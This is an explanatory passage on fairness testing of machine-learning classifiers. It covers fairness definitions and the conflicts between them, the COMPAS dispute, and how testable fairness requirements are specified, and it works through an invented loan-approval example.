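# Fairness testing of machine-learning classifiers, from requirements to monitoring in deployment

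## What fairness testing is and how its steps fit together

Fairness testing is a branch of software testing that runs a decision-making program on chosen inputs to check whether it breaks a stated requirement about treating people fairly. Most programs tested this way use machine learning, in which a computer derives the decision rule from past examples instead of a programmer writing it. Lenders use such programs to judge credit applications, employers to screen candidates, and some American courts to estimate who will reoffend.

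A classifier is a program that puts each case into one of a fixed number of categories. In fairness testing there are usually two. The one the person being judged wants, such as getting a loan, a job interview or release before trial, is called the favourable outcome. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which the decision must not discriminate. Any other information the classifier uses about a person, such as income or savings, is an ordinary feature.

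In an invented example, a loan classifier decides on 1,000 applications. Each applicant belongs to group A or group B, which stand for two values of a protected attribute, and the classifier's input includes the applicant's group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Would repay | 400 | 200 |
| Would repay, and approved | 280 | 124 |
| Would not repay | 200 | 200 |
| Would not repay, but approved | 20 | 20 |

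The classifier approves 300 people in group A, or 50%, and 144 in group B, or 36%. A "positive" is a favourable outcome, here an approval, and it is "true" if the applicant would repay and "false" if not. Among people who would repay, the classifier approves 70% in group A and 62% in group B, which are its true positive rates. Among people who would not repay, it approves 10% in each group, which is its false positive rate. An attribute flip changes the applicant's group in the input and leaves every other feature unchanged. Doing this to each application in turn reverses 30 of the 1,000 decisions, or 3%.

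A real lender would have less data than we have in this example. It sees repayment only from the people it lent to, so it could not count the 196 reliable applicants whom this classifier turns away.

### Fairness bugs and fairness testing

These counts do not show whether the loan classifier is faulty. *Fairness Testing*, a survey of the field by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), defines a fairness bug as any imperfection in a software system that makes its existing fairness conditions differ from the required ones. It defines fairness testing as any activity designed to reveal such bugs by executing code. In the survey's notation, the tester executes a set of inputs *I* on a system *S* to find a mismatch between the required condition *C* and the existing condition *C′*.

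Whether the loan classifier passes depends on the requirement *C*. It meets the requirement of equal false positive rates on these applicants, but there are thirty violations of the requirement that flipping an attribute must not change a decision.

Fairness bugs often occur without any error in the code. *FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) describes the case of Staples, an office retailer whose website often gave discounts to customers within about 20 miles of a rival's store. The pricing rule worked as its designers intended, but low-income customers generally lived farther from those stores and so paid more. By the definition above, this is a fairness bug if and only if someone has required that prices not vary with income in this way.

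Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) object in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* that the field treats the meaning of fairness as settled, even though the usual measures reflect the values of the mostly Western researchers who devised them. The objection is serious, but it applies more to the choice of requirement than to the method of checking it, because a test can show that a system breaks *C* but not that *C* was the right requirement.

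### Verification, audit and mitigation

Formal verification is the method closest to testing, but it aims to prove that a property holds for all possible inputs instead of checking only some of them. *Fairify* (Biswas, 2022) does this for neural networks with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetical constraints can all hold at once. The method divides the possible inputs into regions, simplifies the network for each region, and returns either a certificate of individual fairness or a counterexample.

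Testing can show that a classifier discriminates but can't prove that it doesn't, a point that *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) adapts from a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. A form with ten fields of ten possible values each allows ten billion different applications, so a thousand tests that find no discrimination leave nearly all of them untried.

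In *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, Huang, Hong and Yu (2025) join two copies of a network so that both receive the same ordinary features but different values of the protected attribute, and then search for an input on which the copies disagree. Finding no such input proves individual fairness only if the solver's description of the network is exact and the search has covered every path through it. The number of paths grows fast enough to make the time limit a practical obstacle, and Huang and colleagues report a run that reaches it as inconclusive. The proof also covers only individual fairness. A network that ignored the protected attribute would pass even if its approval rates for the two groups were far apart.

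In practice, researchers combine the two methods. For example, Akash and colleagues use a solver to find a first violation and then search randomly near it for worse ones.

An audit differs from fairness testing in its purpose and in the standing of the people who carry it out. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of software that interprets DNA evidence, uses Birhane and colleagues' definition of an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. An auditor may well run fairness tests, but an audit involves more than performance figures. Companies also audit themselves, although this definition requires independence, and according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) outsiders do not regard those internal audits as credible. New York City has required third-party audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, as *Auditing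 a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes. Fairness testing in the software engineer's sense mostly happens earlier and in-house. Tramèr and colleagues designed their tool for honest developers who want to find faults in their own applications, and they do not address applications that deliberately conceal unfair effects.

Bias mitigation, or fairness repair, changes the system so that it discriminates less, for instance by removing suspect examples from the training data or by retraining the model. Testing leaves the system unchanged, but it provides the only evidence most teams will have that a repair worked. That evidence is worth having because repairs have a poor record. In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) tested 20 software systems, 12 of them from earlier work that aimed to avoid discrimination. They found that techniques for removing discrimination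 failed in many situations, and that the software at worst still discriminated against 98% of one part of the input space. Huang and colleagues also found fairness violations in neural networks that had been retrained with earlier researchers' mitigation methods.

### Why one input is not enough

Unlike a calculator that returns 5 for 2 + 2, a classifier that refuses a loan can't be judged from that one output, because the refusal may be justified. The tester needs something to compare it with.

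Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar decisions, so testers check it by comparing pairs of inputs. A discriminatory pair is two inputs that count as alike under the requirement but receive different decisions. If the requirement forbids group membership from affecting a loan, each of the 30 applications whose decision changed forms a discriminatory pair with its copy in which the applicant's sex was changed. The literature calls either member of the pair an individual discriminatory instance. Records seldom contain two people who differ only in sex, so testers usually have to construct the second member. Group fairness requires that a chosen rate, such as the approval rate, be similar across groups. To test it, testers need a set of people with enough members of each group, and collected data is often sufficient.

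Neither kind of comparison can replace the other. Galhotra and colleagues imagine loan software that approves a random 30% of one racial group and the 30% of another group with the most savings. The approval rates are identical, so a group comparison shows no difference, even though race determines how the software handles an application. They also imagine software that considers only income and savings. Changing an applicant's age doesn't change the decision, so every pair passes. Yet if older people have higher incomes and larger savings on average, the software gives them loans more often.

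### The cycle

Chen and colleagues arrange the steps of fairness testing in a cycle, which they adapted from the general scheme for machine-learning software in *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019).

Fairness testing begins with a fairness requirement, a statement of fair behaviour precise enough to check. For the loan classifier, this might be that approval rates differ between groups by no more than some tolerance. The team derives a test oracle from this requirement, which is the rule for deciding whether an observed output passes or fails. The team then samples inputs from data it has collected or generates new ones, runs the system on them, and applies the oracle to the outputs.

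A pass means little until somebody has assessed test adequacy, the degree to which the tests justify confidence that they would have exposed any remaining bugs. A test set of forty applications with only two from group B would justify almost no confidence. The team records failures in a bug report, which should let an engineer reproduce the fault, find its source and remove it. After the repair, the team runs tests again to check whether the fault is gone and whether the repair has introduced a new one. *Search-Based Fairness Testing* (Mamman, Imam and colleagues, 2023) describes this loop as continuing until the system reaches an acceptable level of fairness. Somebody therefore has to decide what level is acceptable, and it need not be zero bugs.

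After the classifier is released, a program called a runtime monitor checks its live decisions and issues a warning when they break the requirement. Monitoring is needed because test data usually fail to represent future data, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Next year's applicants may have different incomes and jobs, so a classifier that passed on this year's applicants may fail on next year's, even if its code hasn't changed.

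### What a team can test

The system under test may be the model alone or the whole process that leads to a decision. Chen and colleagues divide machine-learning software into five parts, each of which can introduce unfairness:

- The training data may contain features that stand in for a protected attribute, labels that record somebody's prejudice, or a sample in which one group is scarce.
- The training program may discriminate through the way it fills in missing values, or through its hyper-parameters, the settings that control learning.
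- The framework, the software library that supplies the learning algorithms, may have faults of its own.
- The model is the finished decision rule, and most techniques test this part by feeding it inputs and examining its outputs.
- The surrounding software includes data storage and the screens through which people apply.

Testing the data reverses the usual roles, because the test input is then a program that searches the data for bias. This can be worthwhile because removing the protected attribute does not always make a model fairer. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chakraborty and colleagues deleted that attribute from the training data and got a model about as unfair as before. Amazon's model had postcodes but no information about race, and in 2016 its same-day delivery service passed over Black neighbourhoods.

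Chen and colleagues found no fairness testing research on two of the five parts, the framework and the surrounding software. In 2026, Barcomb and colleagues still criticized much of the work for studying isolated models and neglecting the systems around them. For the loan classifier, this would mean testing the approval rule carefully but never examining an application form that drives away half of group B before they submit it.

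### Origins

Researchers tried to measure unfairness in exams before they tried to measure it in software. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this work to the United States Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led people to question the exams used in education and hiring. (In that literature, "test" means the exam itself.) T. Anne Cleary called an exam biased if its predictions for some subgroup were consistently too high or too low. In 1966, Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in employment as unequal chances of being hired for people with equal chances of succeeding in the job. By 1976, researchers had defined several criteria identical to ones used today. The work then largely stopped because the criteria competed and nobody had a clear way to choose among them.

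Software engineers began working on the subject four decades later. In 2015, Tramèr and colleagues argued that programmers should look for unfair effects as rigorously as they look for security bugs. They presented FairTest, a tool that searches data about real users for such effects. In 2017, Galhotra and colleagues published Themis, which generates its own inputs instead. Chen and colleagues consider Themis the first fairness testing approach for machine-learning software to come from the software engineering community.

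Their survey covers 100 papers, 89% of which had appeared since 2019. Database searches in March 2023 produced 7,674 hits, of which 67 were relevant, and they found the other papers by following up citations and writing to authors. Of the 100 papers, 46% dealt with group fairness, 46% with individual fairness and 8% with both. Most of the research was on generating inputs and finding oracles. They knew of no research on adequacy for fairness tests and called for more research on testing after release, so the later steps of the cycle had much less research behind them than the early ones.

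Industry may be further behind. In *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people who build AI systems at a large South American software company. The practitioners' difficulties began at the first step of the cycle, where they found definitions of fairness hard to interpret and apply. Their fairness testing was mostly improvised. Data scientists and programmers did most of it, with little help from professional testers, and several relied on overall measures such as accuracy and precision, which reveal unfairness only when someone compares them between groups. The study covers a single company, and the interviews date from mid-2024.

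## Fairness requirements: the definitions and where they conflict

Researchers have turned several everyday ideas of fair treatment into formulas that a program can check. A classifier often satisfies some of these formulas and fails others, so testers asked to make sure it is "fair" need to know which formulas to use.

In the formulas below, Y is what a person would do (1 if they would repay the loan, 0 if not), Ŷ is the classifier's decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), G is the person's group, and X is the set of ordinary features. A vertical bar means "among", so P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of approvals among applicants in group A.

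### Definitions that compare groups

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires every group to have the same rate of favourable outcomes:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity requires that groups share jobs, loans and university places in proportion to their numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting who will reoffend. The loan classifier's approval rates of 50% and 36% give a selection-rate ratio of 0.72. A ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of adverse impact under a rule from American employment law (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026).

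Demographic parity does not depend on who qualifies. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out that it can rule out even a perfect predictor. A lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 67% of group A and 50% of group B, and so would fail the requirement. Demographic parity also permits some abuses. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) describe employers that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take little care to invite the strongest ones.

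Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity instead, which compares only the people who deserve the favourable outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equal opportunity requires that applicants who would repay a loan have the same chance of approval in either group. To meet this requirement, the loan classifier would have to approve 16 more of these applicants in group B, which would raise its true positive rate there from 62% to 70%. But equal opportunity doesn't restrict decisions about applicants who would not repay, so a classifier could approve all of them in group A and none in group B and still meet the requirement.

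Equalized odds closes that loophole by requiring equal false positive rates as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0

The requirement is meant to make errors fall equally on both groups, so a model that is accurate only for the majority fails it. The loan classifier meets the added condition but still fails the requirement because its true positive rates differ between the groups.

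Equalized odds can go wrong when base rates, the share of each group for whom Y = 1, differ a lot between groups. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, notes that in criminal justice, base rates differ far more between men and women than between any racial groups. A court that wanted equal error rates for both sexes would probably need a higher threshold for detaining men, and would then release some men who were more likely to reoffend than some women it detained.

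Error rates are also only as reliable as the values of Y used to calculate them. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hypothetical city that predicts crime from arrest records. Neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, so someone with no arrest record may just not have been caught. Satisfying equal opportunity on those records would not remove their bias.

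Equal precision, which the literature also calls predictive parity, starts from the decision and looks at what happens afterwards. Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of approved applicants who would repay:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Under this definition, approved applicants should be equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to. In the loan example, 280 of 300 approved applicants in group A would repay (93%), against 124 of 144 in group B (86%). Unlike the other gaps, this one suggests that the lender is more lenient towards group B, since it approves worse risks from that group. The true positive rates suggest that it is harsher.

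Many classifiers first compute a score S, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and approve everyone above a threshold. Calibration applies the same idea to every value of the score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every s

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter version of calibration, which requires, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7 have Y = 1. They argue that without calibration, anyone using the scores has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score can still fail equal precision at a given threshold, because scores above the threshold may be distributed differently in each group.

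A score can be calibrated without being informative. If the lender gave everyone in group B a score of 0.50, which is that group's repayment rate, the score would be perfectly calibrated for group B. With a threshold of 0.60, nobody in group B would get a loan.

| Requirement | Rate compared | Group A | Group B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approvals among all applicants | 50% | 36% | 14 |
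| Equal opportunity | Approvals among those who would repay | 70% | 62% | 8 |
| Equalized odds | Approvals among those who would repay, and among those who would not | 70% and 10% | 62% and 10% | 8 and 0 |
| Equal precision | Would repay, among those approved | 93% | 86% | 7 |

With a tolerance of ten percentage points, the classifier breaks only demographic parity. With a tolerance of five, it breaks all four requirements.

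### Definitions that compare individuals

Fairness through unawareness requires the classifier to predict Ŷ from X alone, without using the protected attribute. Anonymous marking applies the same idea, since examiners who don't know a student's group can't hold it against the student. However, other features can stand in for the attribute, as postcodes did in the Amazon case. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that cannot observe aggressive driving but knows that aggressive drivers prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, although they drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars therefore overcharges members of this group.

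Dwork and colleagues start from the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects with Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. Somebody must first define a distance d(x, y) between any two people, from 0 if they are alike for the task at hand to 1 if they are entirely different. The classifier M assigns each person a probability of each outcome, and D measures how far two people's probabilities differ. The requirement is:

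D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

For a loan, D can be the difference between two applicants' chances of approval. If the applicants are at a distance of 0.1, chances of 70% and 62% are acceptable, but 70% and 55% are not. If the classifier always gives a definite yes or no, D is either 0 or 1, and any two applicants less than 1 apart must get the same decision. The definition therefore suits randomized classifiers better than deterministic ones.

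The hard part is choosing the distance. Dwork and colleagues want it to be public and suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organization could propose it. Even an agreed distance may leave a group unprotected. In their example, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. The distance places people with low scores far from people with high ones, so a lender can show a hostile advertisement to everyone with a low score. This drives away 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority without treating similar people differently.

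Flip invariance requires that an attribute flip never change the decision:

Ŷ(x, g) = Ŷ(x, g′), for every x and all groups g and g′

Flip invariance requires that changing only the protected attribute make no difference to the classifier's output. It is a special case of similar treatment in which the distance between people who differ only in that attribute is zero, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes similar treatment as its generalization. Testers like flip invariance because they need neither a broader measure of similarity nor any knowledge of who would repay. Galhotra and colleagues measure violations as the fraction of inputs for which changing the attribute changes the output. For the loan classifier, that fraction is 3% of its 1,000 applicants.

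Galhotra and colleagues also prove that, over all possible inputs, the gap in approval rates can't be larger than this fraction. The loan classifier's gap can be 14 points, despite a fraction of only 3%, because real applicants are not an even sample of all possible inputs. Much of the gap must come from ordinary features that differ between the groups and that a flip leaves unchanged.

Testing researchers, including Chen and colleagues in their survey, call flip invariance "causal fairness". The name makes sense because changing one input while holding the rest fixed is an experiment on the program. It shows how the attribute affects the program, but not how it affects the applicant's life or whether the altered application describes a possible person.

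Counterfactual fairness, the definition of Kusner and colleagues, takes those wider effects into account. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group, with everything that group membership influences changed as well:

P(Ŷ[G←g] = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ[G←g′] = y | X = x, G = g), for every y and g′

Here Ŷ[G←g′] is the decision the person would have received if their group were g′. To compute it, the team needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each feature arises from the person's group and from unobserved background factors U. The team estimates U from what it knows about the person, changes the group to g′, and recalculates the features and the decision.

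This can differ widely from flip invariance, as in the car insurer example. Suppose a driver's preference for red cars is X = G + U, where G is 0 or 1 and U is aggressiveness. A driver with G = 1 and X = 3 then has U = 2.

- An insurer that sets its price by X alone passes the flip test, because G doesn't enter the calculation. It fails counterfactual fairness, because in the other group the same driver would have had X = 2 and a lower price.
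- An insurer that sets its price by X − G, which equals U, passes counterfactual fairness, because U is 2 in both worlds. It fails the flip test, because changing G to 0 while leaving X at 3 raises the result from 2 to 3.

A flip test would therefore report a bug in the insurer that corrects for the bias and find none in the one that overcharges. But describing the insurers this way assumes that X = G + U is true. Kusner and colleagues concede that such equations generally cannot be falsified, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

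"Counterfactual Fairness" tests its definition on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting their first-year grades. The paper treats every observed score as influenced by race and sex, so instead of using the scores directly, it predicts grades from a hidden quantity, "knowledge", estimated from them. The typical prediction error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all features.

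Counterfactual fairness can also lead to a doubtful decision when the model is right. Suppose an applicant is unemployed because an employer was prejudiced, and so could not repay a loan. They would have the job in the imagined world, so a lender following the definition must disregard their unemployment. That removes the effect of the prejudice from the decision, but the applicant may end up with a debt they can't pay.

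### Why the group definitions conflict

Precision and error rates are tied together by arithmetic. In a group of N people of whom a share p would repay, the number of true positives is TPR × p × N, where TPR is the true positive rate. The number of false positives is FPR × (1 − p) × N, where FPR is the false positive rate. Precision is the share of approvals that are true positives, so (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of false positives divided by the number of true positives:

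(1 − PPV)/PPV = (FPR × (1 − p)) / (TPR × p)

Rearranging gives the identity that Chouldechova published in 2017:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In group A, p is 2/3, so p/(1 − p) is 2. In group B, p is 1/2, so p/(1 − p) is 1. Both groups satisfy the identity:

- Group A: 2 × (20/280) × 0.70 = 0.10
- Group B: 1 × (20/124) × 0.62 = 0.10

If the two groups had the same precision and the same true positive rate, group A's false positive rate would have to be twice group B's. For example, if both groups had 93% precision and a 70% true positive rate, the false positive rate would be 10% in group A and 5% in group B. If group B instead had the same error rates as group A, the lender would approve 140 reliable and 20 unreliable applicants from group B, and precision would be 87.5%, compared with 93% in group A. For a classifier that approves some reliable applicants in each group, all three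 rates can match only if the groups have equal repayment rates or the classifier never approves anyone who would default.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They require calibration in the strict sense, the same average score in both groups among people who would repay, and the same average score in both groups among people who would not. Calibration forces each group's average score to equal its repayment rate. If r is the common average for people who would repay and n the common average for people who would not, then:

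- Group A: (2/3)r + (1/3)n = 2/3
- Group B: (1/2)r + (1/2)n = 1/2

The only solution is r = 1 and n = 0, which means a perfect prediction for every applicant. If the groups had equal repayment rates, the two equations would be the same and imperfect scores could satisfy them.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show that when base rates differ, no useful score except a perfect one satisfies any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration, each applied to the whole range of scores. They also calculate how much unfairness is unavoidable, measured as the gap in approval rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. This sum can't be less than the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR, which measures how well the classifier separates reliable from unreliable applicants. With group A's figures, the minimum is 1/6 × (0.70 − 0.10)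 = 0.10. The loan classifier's actual sum is 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22, so the different repayment rates make less than half of it unavoidable.

Group requirements can also conflict with flip invariance. Hardt and colleagues achieve equal opportunity by giving each group its own threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated score and two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 equalizes the false positive rates at 26.9%. Someone who scores just above 0.30 then gets a positive decision in the second group but a negative one in the first, which a flip test reports as a bug.

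### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a program that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. A "positive" here is a high-risk label, which is unfavourable to the defendant, and a false positive is a person labelled high risk who does not reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have been labelled low risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

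COMPAS's developer, Northpointe (since renamed Equivant, according to *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021)), replied that the tool satisfied equal precision. Among defendants labelled high risk, about the same share of each group reoffended. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica's analysis, argued that calibration was the right test and that COMPAS passed it.

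Chouldechova examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' factual claims were correct. COMPAS was roughly calibrated, and its precision was about equal for the two groups at cut-offs of 4 or higher. Its error rates differed between the groups across the range of cut-offs, including the 7 that some critics preferred to ProPublica's 4.

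Both could be true because the base rates differed. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so p/(1 − p) is 1.04 and 0.64 respectively. Even with equal precision and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because, among defendants who reoffended, COMPAS also labelled a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants as high risk.

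The difference in error rates can still do harm, even though it follows from the arithmetic. Chouldechova considers a policy under which a high-risk label brings a longer sentence. Among people who will not reoffend, the two groups' average sentences then differ by the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label added two years and the gap were 20 percentage points, the difference would be almost five months. Kleinberg and colleagues regard calibration as crucial for a risk tool, but think unbalanced errors may still matter.

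The purpose of the decision can help a team choose a fairness definition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* favours equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive is someone detained who would not have offended. It favours calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold, and suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads only to further checks. On that reasoning, ProPublica used the better measure if courts used the label to detain people, although a judge who reads the score as an estimate of risk still needs a given score to mean the same risk for everyone.

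### When approximate versions can hold together

Few teams need exact equality between groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that practitioners usually accept a gap of a few percentage points, and that many combinations of rates then keep precision, false positive rates and false negative rates all within that gap. They support this with experiments on five real datasets. Whether a model can meet all three requirements depends on the size of the accepted gap and the difference in base rates, both of which a team knows before it trains the model.

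Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that approximate versions conflict too, unless base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The two results are compatible because a larger tolerance allows base rates to differ more, or prediction to be less accurate. If group A's figures in the loan example stay fixed, no set of rates for group B comes within two percentage points of them on all three measures, but some come within three. For example, approving 144 of group B's reliable applicants and 14 of its unreliable ones gives a true positive rate of 72%, a false positive rate of 7% and precision of 91%.

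That solution needs a classifier that predicts group B's repayments better than the present one does, and the lender may not have the data to build it. With a tolerance of five points, the lender could meet the requirement much more easily, without helping anyone in group B. It could refuse 24 of group A's 300 approved applicants at random and approve 16 of the group's 300 refused applicants at random. On average, group A would then have a true positive rate of 66%, a false positive rate of 14% and precision of 90%, all within five points of group B's figures.

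Bell and colleagues also found that the measures can be easier to satisfy together when places are limited, as with a fixed number of loans or interviews. Part of the reason may be that when few people are chosen, true and false positive rates are low in every group, so the gaps between groups are small. One group's rate could still be double another's, and a tolerance set in percentage points could miss that difference.

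Others have looked for ways to reduce the conflict:

- Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjust a trained model's decisions to bring demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision as close together as possible. In their experiments this improved fairness on the different measures with little loss of performance.
- *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) requires calibration of the scores but equal error rates only of the final decisions, which avoids imposing both conditions on the same output.
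- *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) allows people to change their behaviour in response to the classifier, so that base rates can become equal. If compliance generally costs one group more, equal precision then requires different stakes for the two groups, such as a larger reward for the group with higher costs.

Equalizing base rates only in the data is less convincing. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual measures then showed parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers used data from an audit study, a field experiment that compares how employers treat matched applicants.

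Adding more group measures to the requirement does not solve the problem either. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' features differ in any way, a classifier can satisfy every measure on a finite list and still violate another, even when the base rates are equal.

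## Who sets the requirement, and what the law asks for

A tester cannot check a definition such as demographic parity until someone has decided whose applications count, how large a gap is acceptable and who is responsible for these choices. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". Fair treatment could mean equal approval rates, equal false positive rates or something else. Financial background could include income, employment history or place of residence. Taken literally, the requirement would stop a lender from considering whether an applicant can afford the loan.

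### The parts of a testable requirement

Ramadan and colleagues want a fairness requirement to state which people it protects, which attributes must not affect the decision, which features the system may use even if they lead to unequal results, and which definition of fairness applies. A tester also needs to know the tolerance and how much evidence is enough. Finally, the requirement needs an owner, a named person who is responsible for it. For the loan classifier, it could look like this:

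| Part | Requirement for the loan classifier |
|---|---|
| Population | All complete loan applications received in one calendar quarter |
| Attribute and groups | Membership of group A or group B |
| Measure | The approval rate in each group |
| Tolerance | A gap of at most ten percentage points |
| Evidence | At least 400 applications from each group |
| Owner | The head of consumer lending, who must record the reason for any change |

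If the 1,000 applications all came from one quarter, the classifier fails the requirement, because its approval rates for the two groups differ by 14 percentage points and there are enough applications from each group.

Approval rates suit this lender because it knows its own decision on every application, but not who would have repaid. The minimum of 400 applications prevents a handful of decisions from determining the result. With only 20 applicants in group B, one extra approval would raise that group's rate by five percentage points. The owner matters most after a failed test, when the easiest way to pass is to raise the tolerance to 15.

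A list of justified features can matter as much as the tolerance. If the lender regards income as a legitimate reason for unequal approval rates, it can require conditional statistical parity, which compares only people with the same value of a legitimate feature L:

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, G = B), for every l

The classifier could meet this requirement with its 14-point gap intact, provided that differences in income accounted for all of it.

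A feature may also be justified in one part of a system but not in another. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank that uses nationality and place of birth to assess the risk of money laundering, as regulations require. If the bank then passes the resulting risk score to the model that sets credit limits, nationality can influence those limits even though it is not one of that model's inputs. A requirement that covered only the credit model's inputs would not cover this indirect influence.

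### Why people find it hard to agree

Many development teams never write such a requirement. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries. Twelve defined fairness mainly in terms of good, balanced data, ten in terms of how the model behaves towards different groups, and four as an ethical duty. One participant said a model for Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%, but a model could reach 90% while getting every case wrong in a minority that made up a tenth of the data.

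Some teams did better. A data science manager described planning templates that included fairness, and reports that broke results down by gender, age and region. But documentation was inconsistent, and teams often put accuracy, missing features and deadlines ahead of fairness. Several participants worked in fields such as remote sensing, where models are rarely used to make decisions about people, so practice at banks or large employers may be better than these interviews suggest.

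Published advice to practitioners is often no more precise. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025), which covers material published outside academic journals, found 18 passages that define fairness as dependent on ethics and context, and only eight that define it by a statistical criterion. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) attributes vague requirements partly to knowledge about fairness being scattered among legal, ethical and technical specialists.

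The people affected give more specific answers when asked, but not the ones experts usually give. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) showed people with no AI training a credit classifier that used 20 features from a German dataset. Participants chose which features to check for fairness, a measure for each feature, and the most unfairness they would accept.

The 26 people in the main analysis chose an average of six features each. Gender, age and being a foreign worker were the most popular, but 15 people also chose whether the applicant had a telephone, which some considered irrelevant to a loan. The most popular fairness measure was flip invariance, which the study calls counterfactual fairness although it involves no causal model. Nobody chose demographic parity, even though it is among the measures experts use most.

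Participants also set strict tolerances, averaging 6% for flip invariance on age and 3.2% for equalized odds between foreign workers and others. Luo and colleagues contrast these figures with a legal benchmark of 20% and a common industry standard of 10%. The comparison is loose because the 20% refers to a ratio of selection rates and the other figures refer to different measures. The loan classifier, for example, would meet a 6% tolerance for flip invariance but not the legal benchmark.

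These preferences were not very stable, as ten of the 26 people changed their ranking of features during the session. Four others didn't accept the premise of the exercise. They wanted the model to use features that show whether someone can repay, and were not interested in comparing outcomes between groups. The researchers left them out of the main analysis, so its results understate the disagreement. Nearly all the participants had degrees and most were under 40, so they are a poor guide to what borrowers in general would want.

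Discussion doesn't necessarily lead people to agree on a fairness measure. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people without AI training first chose measures individually and then tried to agree in teams of six. One team voted until only two measures were left and then split three to three. It settled on conditional statistical parity as the main test, with flip invariance as a second check to be used if somebody complained. In another team, members explained their choices to each other, but nobody changed their mind. Voting also failed because the team required unanimity, so it turned to a combination of group and individual measures.

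A combined requirement is testable, but the team still has to know which result matters more if a repair reduces the gap between groups while creating more discriminatory pairs. Consultation can show which features people object to and how much unfairness they will tolerate, but the owner has to decide which result takes priority.

### The four-fifths rule

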